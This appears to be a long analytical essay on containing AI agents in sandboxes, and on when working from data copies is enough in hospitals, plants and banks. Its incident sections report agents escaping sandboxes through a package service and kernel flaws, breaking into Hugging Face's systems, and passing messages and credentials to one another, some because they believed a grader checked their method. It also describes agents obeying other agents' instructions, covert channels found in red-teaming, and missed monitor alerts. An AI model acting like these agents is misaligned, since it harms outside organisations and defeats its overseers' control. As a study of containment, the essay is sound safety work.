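Defenders of sandbox testing reply that better tests can narrow the gap. If the test looks exactly like real work, the model has no sign that it is being tested. The clinic is well placed to do this because its snapshot contains real patients' records, complete with typing errors and a doctor's bad habits. For more dangerous tests, realism conflicts with keeping the sandbox sealed. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute gave its agents internet access so that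 they would have a real attacker's tools, and that in a few runs they used it against real systems. The institute has since tightened that access and begun to monitor tests while they run. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The other reply is staged release, in which the owner gives the AI a little real work and extends its access as results come in. The clinic could begin with a silent trial, recording the agent's proposals on live cases without using them. It could then let the agent correct phone numbers for one doctor's patients, and later for all the clinic's patients. The agent's behaviour at each stage is evidence about real use, so less depends on whether the sandbox was convincing. The early stages also limit the damage if the safety verdict was wrong.

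Staged release works best at catching fairly common faults. If the agent makes 200 live changes a day for 30 days, a fault that affects one change in 100 will almost certainly appear. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 45% chance of appearing in those 6,000 changes, so the clinic would need to keep reviewing the agent's work long after a successful trial.

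## The 2026 escapes and the switch to a stored copy of the web

AI laboratories gave P2 its most demanding test in 2026. They run new models in sandboxes to train them and measure what they can do, often without the safeguards built into the versions customers use. Between spring and autumn, agents in several of these sandboxes reached the real internet, and some broke into real companies' systems. By late October, OpenAI had switched its most advanced models from the live web to a stored copy during training.

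### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI intended many of its training and testing sandboxes to have no internet access and to keep agents apart from one another. The sandboxes had one deliberate opening, a service inside the company's research network that supplied software packages and could reach the internet to fetch them. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents first used this service to exchange messages and then to escape the sandboxes.

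The early signs came from ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files, but its sandbox blocked the internet, which made the task impossible. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept trying for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to break into the package service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a protein database file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own, using a shared credential for the service that OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

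In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. In the test, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. The agents' heavy use then overloaded the service, which stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, through a different, previously unknown flaw.

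An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers they were looking for. They found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its live systems.

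The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its cloud accounts and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some copied private data into public datasets. Others changed a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. The main damage to Hugging Face was therefore the exposure of private information. OpenAI's package service failed, and on 19 July agents gained full control of one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

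Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It reported that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. But a sandbox has to contain every agent in it, so running more agents raises the risk of an escape. If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the clinic, running one agent a day for a year, has a 3.6% chance of at least one escape. A laboratory running 20,000 agents has an 86% chance, and if its agents can exchange messages, one that finds a way out can tell the others.

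Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents had already worked out the hidden text from public code, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

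Some agents objected. One noted that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others called the activity unethical and left. OpenAI concludes that its models don't reliably distrust instructions from other agents. The problem resembles prompt injection, except that the instructions came from agents working on similar tasks.

### The missed warnings

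OpenAI could have stopped the agents weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the people leading its response to the July outage still didn't understand how significant the messages were.

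Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, after another alarm, and OpenAI disclosed its role the following day.

OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is biased in the monitors' favour, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

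The clinic would use a version of the model with more safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and controls that customers get. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so. In July, a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

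### Other tests that reached real systems

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside companies' real systems during hacking evaluations. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* ("OpenAI begins training its strongest models offline"), adds that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website during a test that month, read information and changed the site's database. In each of these cases, the test failed to keep the model to its approved targets.

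In a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, a model reached the internet without escaping, because a configuration mistake had left its sandbox connected. Irregular had intended the sandbox to be sealed and had told the models that they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that the invented name of a target happened to match a real web address. The model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data and paused the tests.

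The owner of a sandbox can check for this kind of fault before any agent starts, for instance by trying to open an ordinary web page from inside. This would not find every hidden route out, but it would probably have found an open internet connection. The check is especially important when the agent has been told it is in a simulation, because the agent then has less reason to be careful with what it finds.

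In a test from 25 to 28 July, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. It asked them to attack simulated networks and retrieve a hidden text, and it switched off the model makers' filters against hacking. The instructions listed the approved networks and several forbidden systems, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute considers that omission a possible cause of what happened.

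In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

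According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute stressed that "this was not a case of a model escaping", as CyberScoop reported. That is correct, so the incident is evidence of how agents behave without a seal rather than a counterexample to P2. About 8% of the attempts went beyond the authorised targets.

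Outsiders continued to find traces of agents on public websites. In September, researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, using 3,700 names. In the messages, the agents shared test answers and discussed ways around sandbox restrictions, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Some messages also discussed attacks on the wiki.

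### The September incident

OpenAI had already paused some training once to improve its sandboxes. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that one compromised component would not by itself open a path to the internet.

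On 20 September, about a month later, another internal research model escaped its sandbox. It was doing an ordinary search exercise, using clues in a blog to find information about a person. When the sandbox blocked its search, the model used a gap in the network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had meant to block such contact but had misconfigured the filtering. The known harm was slight compared with July's, but OpenAI stopped training for 11 days.

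In both May and September, agents began looking for other routes when they couldn't get material that their task seemed to require. Neither the September agent nor the agents that left the first messages in May were taking a hacking test. The clinic's agent could easily face the same situation. For example, a referral letter might mention a scan on a hospital server that the sandbox can't reach. The clinic should let its agent mark a record as unresolved and move on, without counting this as a failure. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for recognising impossible tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

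### A stored web in place of the live one

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced that the company had moved frontier training to offline environments. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the models now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI collected and indexed a large number of pages in advance, and the models practise searching and browsing among them. According to *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* ("OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models"; Сизов, 2026), the company judged that current alignment methods, monitoring and internet security were not good enough to justify live access.

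OpenAI is applying the proposal on a very large scale by sealing its agents in with a copy of the web. A saved page may still contain somebody's password, but the agent can't use the password on a service it can't reach. The attack on Hugging Face depended on both finding and using such credentials.

The sandboxes now allow access only to offline resources. They block access to the live internet, other sandboxes and OpenAI's own infrastructure, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) ("Hundreds of billions of tokens spent on safety tests, and AI can still pass messages through the wall"). Some research outside these sandboxes may keep more access. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, high-risk work could use only saved pages, but other research could fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. Research clusters could also keep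 connections to a short list of approved destinations.

The data centres also need outside connections because the researchers work elsewhere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that disconnecting AI data centres would mean moving research teams to them, "in Iowa or wherever". He doubted the safety benefit would justify such a large cost for a company acting alone. OpenAI's change is cheaper because it cuts off the agents' sandboxes but leaves the researchers' connections in place. An agent that escaped its sandbox could still get out through those connections.

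Anthropic had started to restrict live internet access for its newest models in internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had found its three cases in this kind of test.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own barriers

Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI tested the new barriers by having its strongest models attack them, a practice called red-teaming. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They combined several flaws to escape from hardened virtual machines and run code on the computer underneath. They also found new paths to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated.

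To test the isolation between tasks, researchers put agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer and told them to pass a piece of test information from one machine to another. The agents had no network connection and no shared files they could change, but they passed the information through covert channels in the hardware and services that the machines shared.

In most of these tests, OpenAI pointed the agents towards a particular channel or supplied a method for encoding the message. In another, it gave them only a broad list of weaknesses, and they worked out the rest. 机器之心 cautions that this doesn't show agents deciding to collude unprompted. OpenAI was testing whether they could communicate if they tried, which is the right question for P2, since a seal should hold even when the program inside tries to break it.

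Most of the channels were slow and hard to use, but slowness gives little protection against cheating because the answer to a test question may be only a few characters long. An agent that receives it can skip the whole task. The credentials and advice that agents shared in July were also short.

OpenAI resumed frontier training with what it calls "stronger defenses". The new barriers are probably better than the old ones, because each successful attack in the exercise gave engineers something specific to fix. The exercise is weaker evidence that few flaws remain, because a team that finds and fixes ten flaws can't tell from that number alone whether two or two hundred are left. A long series of attacks by new models that found no flaws would be better evidence.

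### What a stored web costs

Models must practise finding information, operating websites and using software because customers will later ask them to do those things. 程 points out that if developers removed such tasks altogether, training would no longer resemble the work. Saved pages are adequate for most reading, but a saved booking page can't confirm an appointment, so OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet. Engineers have to build each simulation and decide how it responds when the agent makes a mistake.

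A stored web will also lack some pages. If a question depends on one of them, the agent has an impossible task, as did the agents that first probed the package service in May. Developers can reduce this risk by checking that every task can be solved with the stored pages, although that takes work and rules out some realistic questions. A model might also notice that the news never changes and conclude that it is being tested.

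Only some of the financial costs are public. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A smaller developer might find the expense and delays harder to bear and be tempted to keep the live connection.

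### Whether better sandboxes would have held

People disagree about what to conclude about sandboxes from the escapes. One view is that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly built and run, and that engineers know how to specify good ones. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, provides much of the evidence for this view. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), he presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments and says he tries hard not to work on AI.

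Green writes that nobody at OpenAI acted on the May warning, and that when the package service crashed in July, the security team merely "slap[ped] on a band-aid" and rebuilt it. The team did not fix a weeks-old flaw in the operating system's kernel. OpenAI's report confirms that agents used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July, on the way to taking over the research cluster. Green leaves out the alarm of 27 June, which staff did investigate, but they let the test continue, so including it would hardly weaken his criticism.

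He also points out that OpenAI was not alone, citing the incidents at Anthropic and a milder one in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. He suspects that the known cases are "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding more agent activity. He cites OpenAI research showing that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next, although nobody has yet seen this outside a laboratory. He concludes from the September incident, which happened just before he wrote, that agents were still getting out.

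Other mistakes support the view that the sandboxes were poor. Irregular left a connection open, and OpenAI misconfigured its filtering in September. OpenAI also gave many agents the same credential and let them use a service that was connected to the internet. Lampson's 1973 rules would have forbidden the agents to use that service unless it was itself confined or its owner had good reason to trust it.

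The opposing view is that capable models will keep finding gaps in sandboxes, however carefully people build them. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) warns that developers "can no longer assume a mere VM" will hold a sufficiently advanced agent. It recommends treating such agents as an advanced persistent threat, the security term for skilled attackers who work on one target for months. Its author says his main job in the experiment was restarting the computer when its kernel froze.

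iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* reaches a similar conclusion about containers, which "don't contain" because the shared kernel has flaws. The author, who works on containers, was not surprised that attackers could combine several flaws, but was surprised by how good agents already were at it. OpenAI has also noticed a change in persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but OpenAI describes a newer internal model that often kept looking for ways to act outside.

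An OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly every post he wrote on X drew five to ten comments that criticised his failure to secure a sandbox or asked why the company couldn't just disconnect its models. He thought the comments reflected a growing gap between the problems most organisations face and those of frontier laboratories. A month later, OpenAI did disconnect its frontier models from the live web in training, so the commenters had a point. But the red-team results suggest that disconnection was harder than they imagined, since agents found new paths to the internet even after the redesign.

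Several parties to this dispute have commercial interests. Trail of Bits sells security consulting, so it benefits when companies worry about their defences, although its argument does little to promote sandboxes. iximiuz Labs teaches Linux and container skills. Ghosh and Prasakis, who wrote about isolation for coding agents, each describe a sandbox of their own. OpenAI has a different interest, because an escape is less embarrassing if it shows a model's extraordinary ability than if it shows poor maintenance. Green's university post gives him no obvious stake in either answer.

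Both views are partly right. Ordinary good practice would probably have prevented the Irregular incident and the September one. It would also have shortened the Hugging Face incident, because staff would have stopped the test in June. But it might not have kept the agents off the internet on 8 July, when they used a flaw that even the package service's maker didn't know about.

A builder can prepare for unknown flaws by using several barriers. If three barriers each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. OpenAI's barriers were less independent than that. On 9 July, its network controls stopped an agent that had escaped its sandbox, but the agent then got out through the package service, which the controls allowed it to use, so one weak service undermined the network controls. OpenAI removed the service from these sandboxes,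 which is safer than defending it because agents can no longer reach it.

OpenAI has kept its sandboxes but no longer relies on them alone. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed containment during research alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block misuse. For P2, that is a retreat from the absolute claim to the more modest one that a sandbox makes escape harder and gives people more time to notice it.

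### Current hacking ability and the call for an air gap

Models have become much better at hacking since the July escapes. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on an earlier network, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

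GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. The conditions helped the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start.

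A company network also has many users, services and passwords to attack, whereas a good sandbox has very few openings. A model that can break into Zero Energy may therefore still be unable to leave a carefully built virtual machine. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is worrying, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was about the same size as Sol, and agents running Sol itself took part. Today's models can do things that Sol couldn't, so a sandbox that would have been secure in July may not be now.

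In October, more than 400 scientists called for an air gap around advanced AI models capable of hacking. This goes further than OpenAI's stored web, because it would also cut the connections researchers use. An air gap would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents would have had no network path to the company, whatever flaws they found. It would also have made the mistakes at Irregular and in September harmless, provided nobody had connected the machines.

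An air gap would not stop agents on the same computer from exchanging messages, and it would have the drawback Adler described. It may be reasonable for a few weeks of dangerous tests, when few people need access. It would be much harder to apply to commercial models, because customers reach them over the internet.

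## Hospitals, industrial plants and banks: when a copy is enough

P5, the claim that the AI stays useful enough under the restrictions, holds for some tasks and fails for others. It depends on how fresh the data must be, whether the AI has to act on the live system itself, and whether anyone can undo a wrong action. OpenAI could move its training to a stored web because a model can practise searching on old pages, but a hospital that wants early warning of a dangerous infection needs current data.

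The clinic's record clean-up is an easy case because week-old data is good enough, a person can copy the corrections back, and the clinic can restore a wrongly merged record from the snapshot.

### Research on patient records

Health research comes closest to the proposal in practice. A researcher studying whether a blood-pressure drug makes elderly patients fall more often needs many records, but last year's are recent enough, and she doesn't need to change any patient's file.

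A researcher studying health records in England would probably work in a secure data environment, a computing platform where approved researchers analyse records that never leave it. It is also called a "trusted research environment" or "safe haven". According to NHS Digital's *Secure data environments*, the organisation that runs the platform can control who uses it, which data they see, what they do there and which findings they take away. The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) sets out guidelines for making these platforms the default for research and analysis. It exempts direct patient care, which needs fewer barriers.

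Everything a researcher wants to take out has to pass output checking. NHS Digital's *Output your results* gives the rules for the national platform. The researcher submits a file with a description of its contents. The file may hold only summary results, not individual patient records. The researcher must replace any count under 10 with a zero or an asterisk and round larger counts to the nearest 5. Staff review the request within three working days and reject it if it breaks the rules.

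Rounding prevents people from working out small numbers by subtraction. Suppose one table shows 43 patients with a rare disease in a county, and another shows 42 in the same county excluding one village. Together they show that exactly one villager has the disease, and the neighbours may know who. After rounding to the nearest five, the tables show 45 and 40, and the true difference could be anything from 1 to 9.

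The checker also has to consider what is already public. In North East England and North Cumbria, the reviewer compares each request with earlier releases (Ball, 2025, *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy*). For very sensitive data, two people review the request separately, and at least one must have had no part in the analysis. Researchers have to submit even a single number they could easily memorise for review. That rule depends on their honesty, and the policy's stated aim is to manage risk, not eliminate it.

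Output checking is a working version of P4, but it suits results that are few, small and standard in form. The region asks each research team to submit no more than five outputs a week. An agent that produced 200 outputs in a day would use up 40 weeks' allowance. Free-text summaries can't leave at all, which rules out the output language models most often produce. An agent could still run the analysis inside, and the researcher could then export a table.

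### Models trained on the records

A trained AI model is much harder to check than a table. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well from the records, and the weights can retain details of individual patients. A decision tree, for example, is a simple model that sorts patients by a series of questions. If a 94-year-old woman is the only patient at the end of a branch, the prediction stored there is what happened to her.

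An outsider may also be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because models often make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. Security researchers call this membership inference. If the data came from an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

Some platforms therefore don't let models leave. UK LLC (2025), which gives researchers access to data from long-running health studies, lets them bring in a model if their application is approved, but allows no model to leave "under any circumstances". Ball's region also forbids the export of trained models. The ban protects patients but hinders research. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other scientists can't reproduce a result without the model behind it.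 Hospitals outside the platform also can't use the model to treat patients, so P5 fails for treatment even though a copy of the data was enough for training.

Better checks might allow platforms to relax the ban. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes SACRO-ML, a software package that warns researchers before training about settings likely to expose records, then attacks the trained model to test what it reveals. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) offers tests for large models trained on health records, designed to distinguish general medical patterns from harmful memorisation of patients.

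Most platforms are probably not ready to rely on such tests. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites interviews with twenty of them that found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing models. The tests also cover only the attacks that testers thought to try, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

### Silent trials in hospitals

A patient's data changes during a hospital stay. Hospitals can account for this with a silent trial, in which an AI runs on real cases as they arrive and researchers record its output without showing it to the doctors. The AI gets current data but doesn't influence treatment.

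In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report that one such trial exposed a serious fault. Their model examined ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. In some infants the swelling goes away by itself, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery. The team wanted the model to distinguish the two groups early and spare some infants painful tests.

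The researchers used kidney images from 294 patients, holding back a fifth of the images to test the model and training it on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.90, which means it would rank a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

From August to December 2020, a separate team ran the model on new patients' scans while the doctors treated those patients as usual. It scored 0.50 on the 523 kidneys in those scans. It classed every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

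The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The retrained model scored 0.91 but still wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys.

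The silent trial revealed this fault without affecting any patient's care. More testing on the original images would not have revealed it, because they had all been through the same processing.

Language-model agents can also do worse on live data. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system of several agents that checks doctors' notes for six side effects of certain cancer drugs. On 263 old notes, the system had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that were real, and a perfect score is 1.

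The researchers then ran it silently for three months in 2025. It picked up new notes each morning, 884 in all, and people labelled the same notes for comparison. It scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These scores also cover judgements about the cause of a side effect and how certain the doctor was, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.92 from the earlier test. But the system scored at least 0.92 on those judgements in that test too, so most of the fall is probably real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to newer note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of cases.

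A model's performance doesn't always fall in a silent trial. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months to predict how long children with heart conditions would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the results were consistent with the earlier test. A hospital can't tell in advance whether its own model's performance will fall, which is a good reason to run the trial.

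But the label "silent trial" guarantees little about quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running one. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the AI's output against what was actually wrong with the patient. Even a well-run silent trial can't show that patients do better, because nobody acts on the output.

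### Sepsis alerts and drug doses

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can develop within hours of a patient's arrival at hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model they tested updates every patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Among patients who developed sepsis, the median time from arrival to meeting the criteria ranged from 3.7 to 8.7 hours across the four systems.

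A hospital can test a sepsis alert on a copy of its patient records, but the alert has to run on live data when it is in use. A copy made at midnight would leave out anyone who arrived at nine in the morning and had sepsis by one in the afternoon.

An alert system has to read current measurements and send a message to a nurse, but it doesn't need permission to edit a record or order a drug. The hospital could even run it on a read-only replica, provided the replica was only moments behind. P1 would then still protect the live records from the AI. The remaining danger would be a wrong or missing alert.

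With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Nurses who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore them, much as programmers approve permission requests without reading them. Testing the model on a copy of the data can't show whether this happens, because no nurse responds to alerts about last year's patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* concludes that the benefit depends heavily on who gets the alert and what they do next.

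Testing can continue after the AI goes live. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied used the new model for alerts while the old one kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site.

An AI that recommends drug doses needs equally current data. If a drug leaves the body only through the kidneys and a patient's kidney function halves overnight, yesterday's dose could eventually produce about twice the intended level in the blood. Nobody can take back a dose once the patient has swallowed it, so a doctor should confirm each recommendation.

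*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for developing an AI that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs. Developers would build it on past records and then test it on records from other places and periods. They would then run a silent trial, a small study with clinicians, and a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, followed by permanent monitoring. A copy of the data is enough for the first two stages, but the other four need current patients.

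### One-way data from industrial plants

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the turbines in a power station. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI with these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre.

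The agencies recommend that a plant push data out to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the control network. The control system sends its sensor readings to a server at the network's edge, which forwards them to outside storage, where the AI reads them. The agencies also advise making the transfer one-way and keeping an auditable record of what passes through. The strictest form of one-way transfer uses a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back even if the software has flaws.

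With one-way transfer, the plant lets data out but guards the way in, because its main fear is that somebody will tamper with the pumps. This is the reverse of the clinic's arrangement, which lets data into the sandbox and guards the way out to prevent a leak. The plant's exported data still needs protection. The agencies warn that attackers could use a central store of operational data to plan a more targeted attack, and that network diagrams and safety documents stay valuable to attackers for years.

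For many tasks, the exported data is enough. The agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. With that much warning, readings a few hours old are nearly as good as new ones. The AI only recommends a repair, and a technician decides whether to do it. If the AI is wrong, the plant may replace a part too early.

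Closed-loop control can't work from a copy of the data. In a closed loop, a controller measures something, makes an adjustment, measures the effect and adjusts again, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If an AI working from a recording orders a valve to close, the recorded water level keeps rising as if the valve were open, so the AI never finds out whether its order was right.

A live feed through a one-way link solves only part of this, because the AI would see the real level but could not send orders back to the valve. The feed may also be delayed. If a tank's level rises 2 centimetres a second and the reading is 15 seconds old, the water is already 30 centimetres higher than the AI's figure. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing that some plants require.

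Engineers can do much of the testing on a simulated plant that responds to the AI's orders. The agencies advise starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in the working plant. They also advise against exposing real operating data in test systems, so a faithful copy of the plant's data may not be the right test material.

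When an AI is part of a control loop, the agencies want a person in it too, and they advise limiting the AI's active control where there isn't one. But nobody can approve each movement of a valve that adjusts several times a second. It is more practical for engineers to set safe limits in advance and have conventional automation enforce them. The agencies recommend such safety thresholds, and a way to return to conventional or manual control when the AI fails.

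Where a plant can't avoid giving AI live control, it can use a very limited model instead of a general-purpose agent. Some industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads. Such a model has one task and no tools to misuse. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants.

### Fraud checks at a bank

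A bank can develop a fraud model entirely on past transactions. Customers have already reported most of the payments they didn't make, so the bank can check the model's predictions against what happened. It can test a hundred versions in a week without delaying any customer's payment.

But if the bank's old system blocked a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so it's hard to check whether the new model classifies it correctly. Criminals also change their methods once a new model starts to catch them, and a copy of past data won't include those new methods. The bank can fill some of these gaps by running the model silently on current payments, as a hospital would.

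Stopping card fraud requires live access, because the bank has to approve or refuse a payment while the customer waits, often in under a second. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments. In live use, the model stops 800 frauds a day and holds up 4,995 genuine payments. If it runs on last night's copy instead, it finds the same 800 frauds too late to stop them, though this can still help the bank trace accounts and refund victims.

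No person can review each decision in that time, so P4 gives little protection before the payment goes through. P3 gives a good deal of protection because the model only needs to read the payment and the account's recent history and return one of two answers. It needs no credentials for moving money and no internet connection. The bank could also limit the damage by switching back to its old system automatically whenever the model flagged more than 2% of payments. In this example, it normally flags about 0.6%.

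Holding a payment is safer than refusing it, because staff can release a wrongly held payment within minutes. If the model lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank often can't recover the money.

### Sorting the tasks

These tasks fall into three groups in the table. In the middle group, the AI needs current data but a person can carry out any action. In the last group, the AI has to act on the live system. The ages are rough judgements.

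| Access | Task | How old the data can be | Can someone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy sufficient | Research on past patients | A year or more | Yes, by correcting the study |
| Copy sufficient | Cleaning up duplicate records | About a week | Mostly, from the snapshot |
| Copy sufficient | Predicting generator failures a month ahead | Hours | Yes, until staff replace the part |
| Copy sufficient | Testing a fraud model | Months | Yes, since no payment changes |
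| Copy first, then limited live access | Finding side effects in doctors' notes | About a day | Usually, if staff check |
| Copy first, then limited live access | Sepsis alerts | Minutes | A false alarm, yes; a missed case, often not |
| Copy first, then limited live access | Advice on drug doses | Since the latest test results | Not once the patient has taken the drug |
| Live access unavoidable | Booking appointments | Seconds | Usually |
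| Live access unavoidable | Blocking payments | Under a second | A refusal, yes; a completed fraud, often not |
| Live access unavoidable | Controlling a valve | A fraction of a second | Often not |

Defenders of the proposal can reply that staged release keeps most of the benefit, because developers can do most of their work on copies, even for tasks in the last group. The example of the kidney model supports this reply, since its worst fault was found before any doctor relied on it.

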